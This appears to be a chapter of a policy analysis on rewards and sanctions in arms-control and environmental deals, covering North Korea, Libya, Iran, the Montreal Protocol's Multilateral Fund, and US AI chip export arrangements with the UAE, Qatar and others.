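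North Korea agreed to shut down the reactor and its reprocessing plant, stop building two much larger reactors, and let IAEA inspectors confirm this. In exchange, an international consortium called KEDO would build two 1,000-megawatt light-water reactors, which are less useful for making weapons material. South Korea and Japan would pay most of the cost. Until the first reactor was ready, KEDO would supply heavy fuel oil, with 150,000 tons due by October 1995 and 500,000 tons a year after that, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American research organisation. The United States also agreed to give formal assurances that it would not use nuclear weapons against North Korea, and to reduce barriers to trade and improve diplomatic relations.

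The negotiators planned the order of the steps carefully. In return for the freeze, KEDO delivered oil in instalments, which it could stop if North Korea restarted the reactor. The new reactors were the reward for larger concessions later. North Korea had to satisfy inspectors about its past plutonium production before KEDO delivered the main nuclear components, and it had to dismantle the old plants by the time the second reactor was finished. Until then, the fuel rods stayed in North Korea in sealed containers monitored by inspectors.

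The deal soon fell behind schedule. Republicans, many of whom disliked it, won control of Congress less than three weeks after the signing, and the money for oil often fell short or arrived late. The United States did not lift most of its trade restrictions until 2000. The first reactor was due in 2003, but builders poured its foundations only in August 2002.

North Korea caused some of the delay. In 1996 one of its submarines ran aground in South Korea while returning to collect agents it had landed days earlier, and in 1998 North Korea fired a missile over Japan, the consortium's second-largest contributor. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* mentions periodic deadlocks but finds that the nuclear parts of the agreement had still moved forward.

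Meanwhile, North Korea was buying centrifuge technology from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Enriched uranium offered a second route to a bomb, one that inspectors at Yongbyon could not see. According to the encyclopaedia article *Agreed Framework*, Joel Wit, who coordinated the agreement's implementation at the State Department, later said that American officials had known about the cheating since 1998.

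President George W. Bush's administration confronted North Korea about enrichment in October 2002. KEDO stopped the oil shipments in November, and North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. It announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003, reprocessed the stored rods, and tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

Defenders of the Agreed Framework say it bought eight years without plutonium production. The small reactor produced about 25 megawatts of heat, so by the rule of thumb from the Indian case it would have made about 5.5 kilograms of plutonium a year if it ran 60 percent of the time. Over eight years that is 44 kilograms, enough for seven devices like India's first. The two larger reactors would have made far more each year, but they deteriorated so badly during the freeze that North Korea never finished them. The United States spent about $400 million on its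 share of the deal, mainly on oil, which seems cheap for this result.

Critics answer that the United States was paying a cheat. North Korea took the oil during a famine that threatened the government's survival, and used the time to start a second programme. If it had always meant to do so, the freeze only changed which kind of bomb it worked on first. Wit's date of 1998 doesn't settle whether North Korea never intended to stop or was hedging against American unreliability, because the reactors and the diplomatic benefits were already well behind schedule by then.

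Both readings are partly right, but the cheating does not show that ending the freeze was wise. In 2002 the enrichment programme was probably still years from producing enough material for a bomb, and North Korea first showed foreigners a working plant in 2010. The fuel rods could supply plutonium within months. Stopping the oil punished North Korea for enriching uranium, but it also gave it an excuse to resume producing plutonium, which was the faster route to a bomb. Still, the United States had no obvious alternative, since continuing the shipments would have taught North Korea that it could secretly violate the deal without penalty.

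Negotiators tried again, and in 2007 North Korea agreed to disable Yongbyon in return for more oil. It blew up the reactor's cooling tower in 2008, but the deal broke down over how inspectors would check its declaration.

### Libya gives up its equipment

Muammar Gaddafi's government had spent decades trying to obtain nuclear weapons without getting close. On 19 December 2003 it announced that it would give up the effort. Hart and Kile report in *Libya's renunciation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and ballistic missiles* that Libya also renounced chemical and biological weapons and agreed to keep only missiles with a range of 300 kilometres or less.

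Libya moved quickly to disarm. In January 2004 an American aircraft took away about 25 tonnes of documents and components, including weapon plans that Khan's network had sold to Libya, and in March a ship collected another 1,000 tonnes of equipment. Inspectors got access to the laboratories and interviewed the scientists. Libya also destroyed thousands of unfilled chemical bombs. The government that took over in 2011 found some chemical shells that Gaddafi had not declared, but there is no sign that he kept a nuclear programme.

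Libya's main reward was an end to its isolation. American diplomats returned to Tripoli in February 2004. That September, President Bush ended the main economic sanctions and released Libyan assets in the United States, according to Fox News' *FOX Facts*. Full diplomatic relations followed in 2006. Western oil companies came back, but neither Britain nor the United States promised to defend Gaddafi.

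Officials disagreed about why Libya accepted. The Bush administration gave some of the credit to the invasion of Iraq. According to the Arms Control Association, a State Department spokesperson also pointed to the October 2003 interception of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. The Congressional Research Service's *Disarming Libya* gives more weight to 30 years of sanctions, which had held back oil exports and made foreign investment very attractive.

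The timing supports a mixture of these explanations. Libya approached Britain in March 2003, just as the Iraq war was starting, so fear may have played a part. But Martin Indyk, a former American official, wrote that Libya had already offered in 1999 to discuss its weapons programmes. The intercepted shipment came seven months into the talks, so it can't explain why they began, though it probably made further denial pointless.

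Sanctions relief was also tied to a separate dispute. Libyan agents had bombed an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988, killing 270 people. Libya accepted responsibility in 2003, and the United Nations ended its sanctions that September (PBS, 2003), before Libya announced that it would give up its weapons programmes.

Libya agreed to pay up to $10 million for each victim, in stages tied to the relief it received. Each family would get $4 million when UN sanctions ended, another $4 million when US sanctions ended, and $2 million when the United States removed Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. A Swiss bank held the money in escrow. The last stage ran years late, but both sides stood to lose something if they stopped halfway.

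At first Gaddafi recommended giving up weapons programmes to others. In July 2009 he told a summit that Libya had been close to a nuclear weapon and urged Iran not to build one, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Libya Nuclear Chronology* (2011). Inspectors had found nothing to support his claim about Libya. A few months later his government held back its last highly enriched uranium for a month, complaining that the rewards had been too slow.

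In February 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi. NATO countries began bombing his forces in March, after the Security Council authorised military action to protect civilians, and rebels killed him in October. Within days of the first air strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry said the 2003 deal had been a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, contrasted Gaddafi's surrender of his equipment with Iran's refusal to do the same. In 2018 the American national security adviser, John Bolton, proposed Libya as the model for disarming North Korea, and a North Korean vice-minister angrily rejected the comparison.

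These statements are convenient for governments that wanted to keep their programmes anyway, and North Korea had already tested two bombs by 2011. Gaddafi's programme was so far behind that he might well have had no usable weapon by 2011 even if he had continued. Still, a dictator who compared Gaddafi with Kim Jong Il would have had reason to hesitate before disarming. The countries that had welcomed Libya's disarmament in 2003 bombed its government eight years later, and they could not easily have promised at the time never to do so.

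### The nuclear deal with Iran

Iran's programme was much larger than Libya's. By 2015 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, and American officials estimated that it could produce enough material for one bomb within two or three months. That July it reached an agreement with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union.

Iran would keep about 6,100 centrifuges and enrich uranium with some 5,000 of them. For 15 years it would enrich to no more than 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride. It removed the core of an unfinished reactor that could have made plutonium and applied the Additional Protocol. Inspectors could also watch the mines and centrifuge workshops, so a secret programme would have needed a secret supply chain. Together, the limits would have lengthened the time Iran needed to make material for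 one bomb to about a year.

Iran shipped out most of its enriched uranium in December 2015 and dismantled its surplus centrifuges. The other governments lifted the main nuclear sanctions only after the IAEA confirmed these steps on 16 January 2016. Iran then regained access to tens of billions of dollars held abroad, and its oil exports roughly doubled. If Iran broke the deal, any of the other governments could restore UN sanctions within about a month, and no other member of the Security Council could veto this. This provision, known as snapback, was meant to raise q, the chance that Iran would lose the benefit if it broke the deal.

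The IAEA regularly reported that Iran kept to the main limits, apart from twice slightly exceeding its heavy water allowance. Iran complained, with some reason, that foreign banks were still too wary of American law to do business with it.

President Trump took the United States out of the deal on 8 May 2018, objecting that its limits would expire and that it did nothing about Iran's missiles or the armed groups Iran supported. These were real gaps, but Iran had not agreed to close them. The renewed American sanctions also applied to foreign companies that dealt with Iran, so most European firms left even though their governments still backed the agreement. Those governments could keep their promise to lift sanctions, but they could not deliver much of the trade that made the promise valuable.

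Iran stayed within the limits for about another year. From mid-2019 it broke them in steps, enriching uranium to 20 percent in January 2021 and 60 percent that April. President Biden tried to revive the deal, but Iranian negotiators wanted a guarantee that no later president would leave it, and Biden had no legal way to give one. In November 2024 Iran's stockpiles of uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent were still growing, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran signals willingness to halt stockpile expansion, Grossi says*.

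### After the strikes on Iran

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Before the attack Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said this could be enough for up to ten bombs. Most of the uranium probably survived, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. That September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections, but the arrangement soon collapsed, after Britain, France and Germany used the snapback provision to restore UN sanctions.

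The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed Khamenei. In June, Pakistan helped arrange a 14-point memorandum that declared a permanent end to the fighting and gave negotiators 60 days to work out a final deal. *What remains of the Iran deal as fighting rages* (Krauss, 2026) sets out its terms. Iran repeated that it would not acquire nuclear weapons and agreed in principle to dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision, by a method to be settled later. It also promised to let commercial ships through the Strait of Hormuz. The United States would waive its sanctions on Iranian oil at once and end its naval blockade within 30 days. A final deal was to include a $300 billion reconstruction fund, though nobody had explained where the money would come from.

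On nuclear matters, the deal came close to paying Iran for promises alone. The American Treasury quickly licensed Iranian oil sales until 21 August, and members of both parties in Congress complained that Iran had given only vague nuclear commitments in return, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*. But the waiver was easy to revoke, and the United States cancelled it about three weeks after the signing, following Iranian attacks on ships in the strait.

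Cancelling the sanctions relief did not make Iran resume complying. IANS's *Iran accuses US of violating June MoU after sanctions relief reversal* (2026) reports that the Iranian government called the cancellation a breach of the memorandum and blamed Washington for the consequences. Xinhua's *Is the U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding still alive?* (2026) describes how each country claimed the other had broken the agreement first. The memorandum's wording encouraged this dispute. Iran thought it had won the right to manage traffic through the strait, while the United States thought the strait was simply open. Even when a provider can stop a benefit at once, both sides still need to agree on what counts as a breach.

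The memorandum expired on 17 August. In September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) notes that new penalties are unlikely because Russia and China can veto them.

Inspectors have still not seen the bombed sites. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the only inspections of the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station. Iran told the IAEA in November that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening to bomb its nuclear facilities (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). It also wants assurances that nobody will misuse information about its programme. These objections may be an excuse for hiding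 its uranium, but a government that expects another attack does have a reason to hide it.

As of early December the fighting has not ended and the talks are stuck. Trump now wants an agreement that no future president can reverse, according to Daily Pakistan's *Trump seeks 'Forever Nuclear Deal' with Iran* (2026). Biden's negotiators could not offer Iran such a guarantee in 2022, and Trump's withdrawal in 2018 is the main reason Iran would ask for one.

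### Who broke the deals, and what each side could take back

| State | First serious breach | Could the provider stop the benefit? | Could the state undo its concession? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Russia seized Crimea in 2014 | Not the fuel or money already delivered; the assurances depended on goodwill | No |
| North Korea | Disputed: late American deliveries, or secret enrichment by 1998 | Yes, the oil | Yes, within months |
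| Libya | None on the nuclear terms | Yes, by restoring sanctions | Not without starting again |
| Iran (2015 deal) | The United States left in 2018 | Yes, within months | Largely, within about three years |

Spaniel's model suggests that a state's ability to resume its programme should make the provider keep its promises. North Korea and Iran both kept that ability, but the United States still stopped the benefits, and both states then resumed their programmes. The Bush and Trump administrations seem to have believed that they could withdraw the benefits without ending up with an armed opponent, because more pressure would bring a better deal or a different government. Each had inherited its agreement from the previous administration, and each included officials who had opposed that agreement from the start.

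The ability to resume a programme still had some value for the recipient. Iran's growing stockpile of enriched uranium brought the Biden administration back to negotiations in 2021, whereas Ukraine had no comparable way to respond to Russia in 2014. But the same ability also made Iran a target for attack in 2025.

Irreversible concessions gave providers more lasting results. Ukraine and Libya still have no nuclear weapons. But these concessions were easier to get because what each government gave up was worth less to it than it appeared. Ukraine could not launch or maintain its warheads, and Libya could not get its centrifuges to work. A state with a working programme would probably demand more in return for destroying it, especially now that it can point to what happened to Ukraine and Libya.

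### Rewards and sanctions across many cases

Four deals are too few to show whether rewards work better than punishment. Larger studies help a little. Philipp Bleek counts about thirty governments that have explored building nuclear weapons, ten of which succeeded. Most of the others stopped without any bargain as explicit as these four. South Africa, one of the ten, dismantled six finished bombs around 1990 because its government no longer thought it needed them.

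Rupal Mehta's 2020 book *Delaying Doomsday* compares rewards and threats across states that started nuclear programmes, and finds that rewards are most likely to persuade a government to stop when it also faces the threat of military force. Libya in 2003 fits that pattern. However, the finding is hard to interpret because the United States chooses which governments to make offers to, and may well choose those that already look willing.

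Gary Hufbauer and colleagues examined about 200 sanctions episodes since 1914, covering disputes of every kind, and judged 34 percent at least partly successful. Robert Pape had reviewed an earlier version of their list in 1997 and accepted only 5 of its 40 claimed successes, because he thought that force or something else explained most of the rest. Nobody seems to have compiled an equally large count for inducements, perhaps because governments often make such offers privately and don't like to admit paying an adversary.

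Comparing rewards with sanctions is also partly misleading, since the main reward for Libya and Iran was relief from sanctions. Such relief requires little of the provider and is easy to reverse, but a provider can offer it only to a state it has already punished, and the state must believe that the punishment will end. If American threats mostly worked on governments that depended on American aid, as Miller argued, the states that continued their programmes and later had to be offered rewards were unusually determined or unusually isolated. Deals with them are therefore likely to have worse results than similar deals with an ordinary government would.

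## The ozone treaty's fund for developing countries

The weapons deals each tried to change the course of one determined government, whereas the Montreal Protocol of 1987 set limits for every country on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. From 1991, a fund paid developing countries for the cost of meeting those limits, and nearly all of them complied. China and India would probably have stayed out for years without the money, but the treaty also banned trade in these chemicals with non-members, and the problem was easier to solve than most.

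### Why China and India stayed out

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the cheap and stable chemicals in refrigerators, foam and spray cans, could destroy this ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, in Montreal, governments agreed that rich countries would halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999.

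Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year got an extra ten years to comply. The negotiators accepted that these countries would need money and technology but did not settle who would provide them.

China and India refused to join the treaty. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, counts twelve CFC factories in China and four in India by 1989. The two countries still used few CFCs, but one estimate at the time projected that they would account for a third of world consumption by 2008. Both governments thought the rich countries had caused the problem and should pay for it. The rich countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but used 88 percent of the CFCs.

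The 1987 treaty already banned trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, explains why the ban wasn't enough. A country that could not make CFCs had good reason to join, because otherwise it might not be able to buy them. But China and India could make their own, and could have sold them to other countries outside the treaty.

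In London in June 1990, the treaty's members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), the fund would have $160 million for its first three years and up to $80 million more as other countries joined. Britain offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers of ozone-depleting chemicals joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

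China was keener than India. Its exporters wanted to keep selling refrigerators abroad, and its environment agency stood to gain authority and training from running the projects. In India, two-thirds of the users were small or informal businesses that the government could not easily find. Indian officials also feared having to buy substitutes that only foreign companies could make. To address that concern, the London amendment required members to take "every practicable step" to transfer the new technology on fair terms.

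### How the Fund pays

The Fund covers "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of complying with the treaty. Suppose a refrigerator factory must spend $900,000 on new equipment, and the new coolant adds $100,000 a year to its running costs but saves $20,000 a year in repairs. If the Fund covers two years of the net increase in running costs, the grant is $1,060,000. The rules also cover patents, royalties and retraining, but they require the cheapest effective option.

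The word "agreed" matters because a government can't set the amount on its own. In 1995 the Indian magazine Down To Earth complained in *The phase continues* that the Fund had provided just over $10 million of an expected $2 billion. In 1997 Development Alternatives' *The Montreal Protocol the first decade of the first global environmental agreement* put India's net cost at $1.6 billion. The Fund had approved $24 million by then. India later got more, though far less than $1.6 billion, and still stopped making CFCs in 2008, before its 2010 deadline. The early estimates were probably far too high, either because nobody yet knew what the substitutes would cost or because India was bargaining.

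An executive committee approves the projects. It has seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries. They decide by consensus if they can, and otherwise by a two-thirds vote that must include a majority of each group. Neither donors nor recipients can outvote the other side, so the recipients have more control than they have over a World Bank loan. The committee has still been strict. At its third meeting, it rejected every work programme submitted by the agencies running the projects.

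The London amendment also linked donors' and recipients' obligations by stating that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on the promised money and technology. If inadequate help left a country unable to meet its limits, it could notify the other members, and they had to consider the case before starting non-compliance proceedings against it. This gave recipients some protection against the commitment problem, since donors that stopped paying could expect recipients to stop complying.

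The grace period gave developing countries an incentive to use more CFCs. They could legally increase their use until July 1999, when the treaty froze their consumption at the 1995–97 average. A country that used more in those years got a higher ceiling and could expect the Fund to pay for converting the additional factories. In 1996 China applied for money to convert a plant that made halons, ozone-damaging chemicals used in fire extinguishers, while it was building other halon plants. The committee disallowed this kind of funding. It also refused to pay for converting plants built after mid-1995, and required a country to show that its total consumption was falling before it could get money to close or convert a factory.

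Over time the committee moved from paying for single factories to agreements covering a whole industry or country. In 1999, for example, it agreed to pay China $150 million in instalments to close its CFC production. Under such agreements, the government accepts a limit for each year and gets the next instalment after independent checks confirm that it met the limit. In plans to phase out HCFCs, the less harmful chemicals that replaced many CFCs, the committee holds back the last 10 percent of the money for servicing refrigerators and air conditioners until the plan's final year, according to a funding report by the treaty's technical and economic panel (TEAP 2026). This is mostly payment on performance. It has an advantage over the loans for policy reform because a factory that has replaced its equipment usually has to spend money to go back to the old chemical.

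Governments also needed to control what crossed their borders. CFC smuggling grew so quickly in the 1990s that in some American ports only narcotics were more valuable as contraband. In 1997 the treaty's members agreed to license their imports and exports of the controlled chemicals. The Fund has helped pay for licensing offices and for training customs officers.

### The ban on trade with outsiders

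From 1990 members had to stop importing CFCs and halons from countries outside the treaty, and from 1993 they had to stop exporting these chemicals to them. The ban was also meant to cover products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Negotiators considered extending it to goods made using the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs, but experts judged that impractical.

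The economist Scott Barrett argues in Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009) that the ozone treaty needed both the payments and the ban on trade with non-members. The payments ensured that poor countries didn't lose by joining, and the ban penalized any country that stayed out. Members had reason to enforce the ban, because otherwise production they had stopped at home could move to countries outside the treaty. Barrett says they never had to, because the threat was enough. Export controls on AI chips might work similarly.

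This fits the earlier model, in which a fund that pays only the compliance cost, c, leaves out the premium needed to deter cheating. A trade ban can make up for this by making the state lose from being outside the deal. With the earlier numbers and a provider that always withholds benefits after a breach, a payment of 10 is enough if the state would lose at least 2.2 a year outside the deal. In practice, the ban did more to deter states from staying out than to deter members from cheating, although members could also suspend a cheat's trading rights.

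Pfluger thinks the payments mattered more than the threat of sanctions. The timing supports this, because China and India held out against the ban until they were promised money. But the payments and the threat also reinforced each other. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* counts 13 developing countries among those that joined in the year after London. Each new member left India with fewer places to sell its CFCs, and Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* attributes India's decision to join to this shrinking market and the promised payments.

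Chinese refrigerator makers that exported to treaty members would have had to stop using ozone-depleting chemicals even without the Fund's money. Companies that sold only within China, including many foam makers, had no foreign customers pushing them to switch, and research cited by Pfluger found that the Fund's money motivated them to do so. The payments seem to have changed the behavior of at least these companies.

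### What the Fund achieved

By 2025 the Fund had approved $4.49 billion and paid out $3.90 billion, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. It has supported 10,584 projects in 144 countries. Approvals average less than $130 million a year, or under $1 million a year per country, and most of the money went to the larger users of ozone-depleting substances.

Developing countries no longer report consuming CFCs or halons, apart from small exempted uses. The Ozone Secretariat said in November 2026 that countries had phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances worldwide. Developing countries are due to phase out HCFCs by 2030, and the Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) confirms they are ahead of schedule.

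The Fund was only partly responsible for this. As rich countries stopped using CFCs, manufacturers everywhere redesigned their products, and developing countries would eventually have bought the new designs. Without the Fund, the change would probably have come years later, and China and India would have built many more CFC factories in the meantime.

Since 2016 the treaty has also covered HFCs, which replaced the earlier chemicals. HFCs do not damage ozone, but they do warm the climate. Almost all members have met their first HFC targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). But funding is shrinking. In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million for 2027–29, of which only $360 million is new, down from $965 million for the previous three years. The treaty's experts had estimated a need of between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*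 (2026). Donors could reply that the Fund had not spent the money it already had, which the Environmental Investigation Agency had complained about.

### Russia misses its deadline

The most serious breaches of the 1990s came from former communist countries. The treaty classed Russia as a developed country, so it had to stop making CFCs by 1996 and could not draw on the Multilateral Fund. In 1995 Russia, Ukraine, Belarus, Poland and Bulgaria warned that they would miss the deadline. Their economies had collapsed, and Russian factories could earn foreign currency by selling CFCs, some of which ended up on the black market.

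In such cases, a small committee of member states first looks for a friendly solution and reports to the full membership. The members can offer help, issue a warning or suspend a country's rights under the treaty, and they chose mainly to help. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 8th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* describes how the committee reviewed each request for extra time, up to 2000. By then the Global Environment Facility, a separate international fund, had authorised about $110 million for nine countries. The members also restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals, over its objections. With more money from donors, Russia closed its CFC factories at the end of 2000.

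The members gave Russia more time and money after it broke the rules, much as the World Bank did with its borrowers. This worked better with Russia, probably because Russia was more unable than unwilling to comply, and because closing a few factories was a simple task that outsiders could check. The same leniency may not work with a government that does not want to comply.

### The CFC-11 breach

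In 2018, scientists reported that worldwide emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, had been rising since about 2012. Countries had reported almost no production since 2010, so someone was producing it secretly.

Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced much of the rise to eastern China. They used measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where CFC-11 concentrations jumped whenever polluted air passed over, and jumped higher after 2012. The team used weather data to simulate where the air had come from and located the source mainly in the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, as Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* explains. Eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–17 than in 2008–12. According to Science News'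 *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*, that was 40 to 60 percent of the worldwide increase.

The gas most likely came from new production. Reporters and campaigners had already found evidence that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11, and the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* notes that the authorities had closed some illegal plants. Foam makers can go back to CFC-11 without buying much new equipment, so in this case the earlier conversion had done little to stop them from doing so.

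Emissions then fell quickly. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021), which used the same two stations, put eastern China's emissions at about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, below the average for 2008–12. The treaty's members adopted two decisions calling for more research and better enforcement, but did not formally penalise China.

China had taken the Fund's money to end CFC production, but some of its companies then resumed it. The government does not seem to have wanted this, and outside measurements showed it where to look. The episode is therefore good evidence that monitoring can help a willing government enforce its own rules, but weaker evidence about whether the threat of losing benefits brings compliance, because the members did not carry one out.

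Detection also depended partly on luck. Licences, customs records and official reports all missed the breach, and scientists could find the source only because monitoring stations were downwind. Nobody has located the source of the rest of the increase. The Conversation (2019) pointed out that the global network has gaps, and the members have been slow to fill them. The Fund decided in July 2026 to pilot new monitoring projects (Multilateral Fund, *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee*, 2026), but in November the members could not agree on arrangements for countries that would host stations. Measured emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, still don't match what countries report.

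### What made ozone easier

Barrett calls the starting conditions "unusually favorable". Everyone would suffer from a thinner ozone layer, and replacing the chemicals cost little compared with the skin cancer it would prevent. Fairly few chemical companies made CFCs, and they were also the best placed to sell the replacements. The Fund spent much of its money on equipment, chemicals and expertise from rich countries, so their industries had reason to support it.

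Cheap substitutes for CFCs were partly a result of the treaty. DuPont, the largest American producer, had stopped most of its search for substitutes around 1980 and resumed it only in 1986, when regulation looked likely. Many of the new chemicals cost five to ten times as much as CFCs. An American tax on CFCs, which rose from $1.37 a pound in 1990 to $5.35 in 1995, narrowed the gap. Companies also invested because they knew customers would soon have no legal alternative. A firm rule can therefore help to create technology that makes compliance cheap, but only if engineers can find it.

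The Fund has no obvious equivalent for frontier AI. A refrigerator with a new coolant still keeps food cold, but a government that gives up its own frontier programme cannot buy a full substitute, and engineers cannot calculate its loss from a list of equipment. A secret training run also leaves no trace in the air that a neighbouring country could measure. The Fund's method would better suit smaller requests, such as customs checks on chips, where most costs are fairly easy to estimate.

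## AI chips, models and training offered to other states since 2024

Since 2024 the United States has let selected countries buy AI chips, at full price, if they guard the chips and keep them out of Chinese hands. The ozone treaty's fund, by contrast, paid countries to meet a standard that applied to everyone. China has offered training and free models on much looser terms than the American ones. American offers and threats got some companies and governments to drop Chinese suppliers or tighten customs rules, but neither country appears to have required recipients to regulate the safety of AI models in return for its help.

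### How G42 gave up its Chinese suppliers

G42 is an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In 2023 it used equipment from Huawei and owned shares in Chinese technology companies. It also wanted Nvidia's best chips, which from that year American companies could send to the UAE only with a licence. American officials pressed G42 to choose between the two countries. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said it would phase out Chinese hardware, and a few weeks later the company said it had sold its Chinese shares.

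In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies signed an assurance agreement after consulting the US and UAE governments. G42 would run its services on Microsoft's cloud and follow security rules about who could use the technology. Smith said Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London if G42 broke its promises. The agreement also committed the companies to responsible AI, but they did not publish the text, so it is unclear whether that part required anything specific.

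The G42 deal is probably the best recent evidence that an offer of AI technology changed a recipient's behaviour. G42 gave up its working relationships with Chinese suppliers to get American chips, and it had to do so before it got most of the reward. In *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) write that President Biden's officials spent months helping to broker the deal and then failed to reach a broader agreement with the UAE. Microsoft and the Emiratis grew frustrated as they waited for licences.

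The change was limited to one company, G42. An Abu Dhabi fund reportedly took over G42's Chinese investments, and the UAE continued to trade with China.

### The Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have replaced such case-by-case bargaining with fixed terms for the whole world. The rule divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips almost without restriction. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, still could not buy them. Most countries fell into a middle group, and the size of each one's allowance depended partly on what its government and companies did.

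A company in the middle group could buy the equivalent of about 1,700 Nvidia H100s a year without a licence, enough for most research and small businesses. Beyond that, each country could import up to 50,000 H100-equivalents between 2025 and 2027. The cap doubled to 100,000 if its government signed an agreement with the United States on export controls, clean energy and technology security. A company from the middle group that met strict standards for physical security, cybersecurity and staff vetting could apply for trusted status, which would let it buy up to about 320,000 over two years, more than three times the cap for a country that had signed an agreement.

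Large American cloud companies could also earn trusted status. They had to keep most of their AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than a quarter of it in the middle group of countries, with no more than 7 percent in any one of them. For example, a company with a million chips could have installed up to 70,000 in India.

The rule also barred companies from storing the weights of the most powerful closed models in embargoed countries, and allowed them to export those weights only to organisations from the allied group, under strict cybersecurity standards. These restrictions were a safeguard against theft, and did not require anyone to test what the models could do or to limit how people used them.

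Many governments disliked their place in the ranking. India and Israel complained about their exclusion from the top group, which also left out Poland, Portugal and Switzerland. Chip and cloud companies objected that the caps would reduce their sales. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought the basic structure sound, but noted that the rule weakened its own incentives by not saying that a country could move from the middle group to the top one. They suggested telling governments that promotion was possible, while keeping the exact requirements vague to preserve bargaining power. But vague requirements would also weaken the incentive. The Millennium Challenge Corporation's scorecard worked best on countries that could see which indicators they had to improve.

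On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes the decision to protests from industry and American partners. No country earned a higher cap, so nobody knows whether the reward would have worked.

### Chips for the Gulf

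President Trump went back to making separate deals with individual states. During his visit to Abu Dhabi that same week, the United States and the UAE announced a data-centre campus that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. The UAE promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones, to prevent the diversion of chips, and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those planned in the UAE.

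The chips arrived more slowly than the announcements suggested. In September 2025 Microsoft got licences to bring chips equivalent to about 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s into the UAE. That November the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned company, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips each, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

In July 2026 the United States loosened its export controls on the UAE for AI chips, military equipment and satellites. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips*, connects the change to the UAE's growing role in American strategy towards Iran and to the revenue American companies stood to gain, neither of which has much to do with how well the UAE guards its chips.

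Qatar got its deal on 23 November 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the department will authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, with 100,000 for Qatar's national AI company and 200,000 for data centres that American companies run in Qatar. The department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, will monitor the deal's conditions, which cover physical access, remote access and checks on customers. The announcement mentions Qatar's promise in May 2025 of an economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion, including investment in the United States, but no condition on the safety of AI models.

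The Qatari company alone can therefore buy as many chips as the Diffusion Rule would have allowed all of Qatar under a government agreement. Each of the new chips is also probably more than twice as powerful as an H100. Dow Jones' *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia's partners plan to use more than 200,000 Nvidia chips in Israel by 2030.

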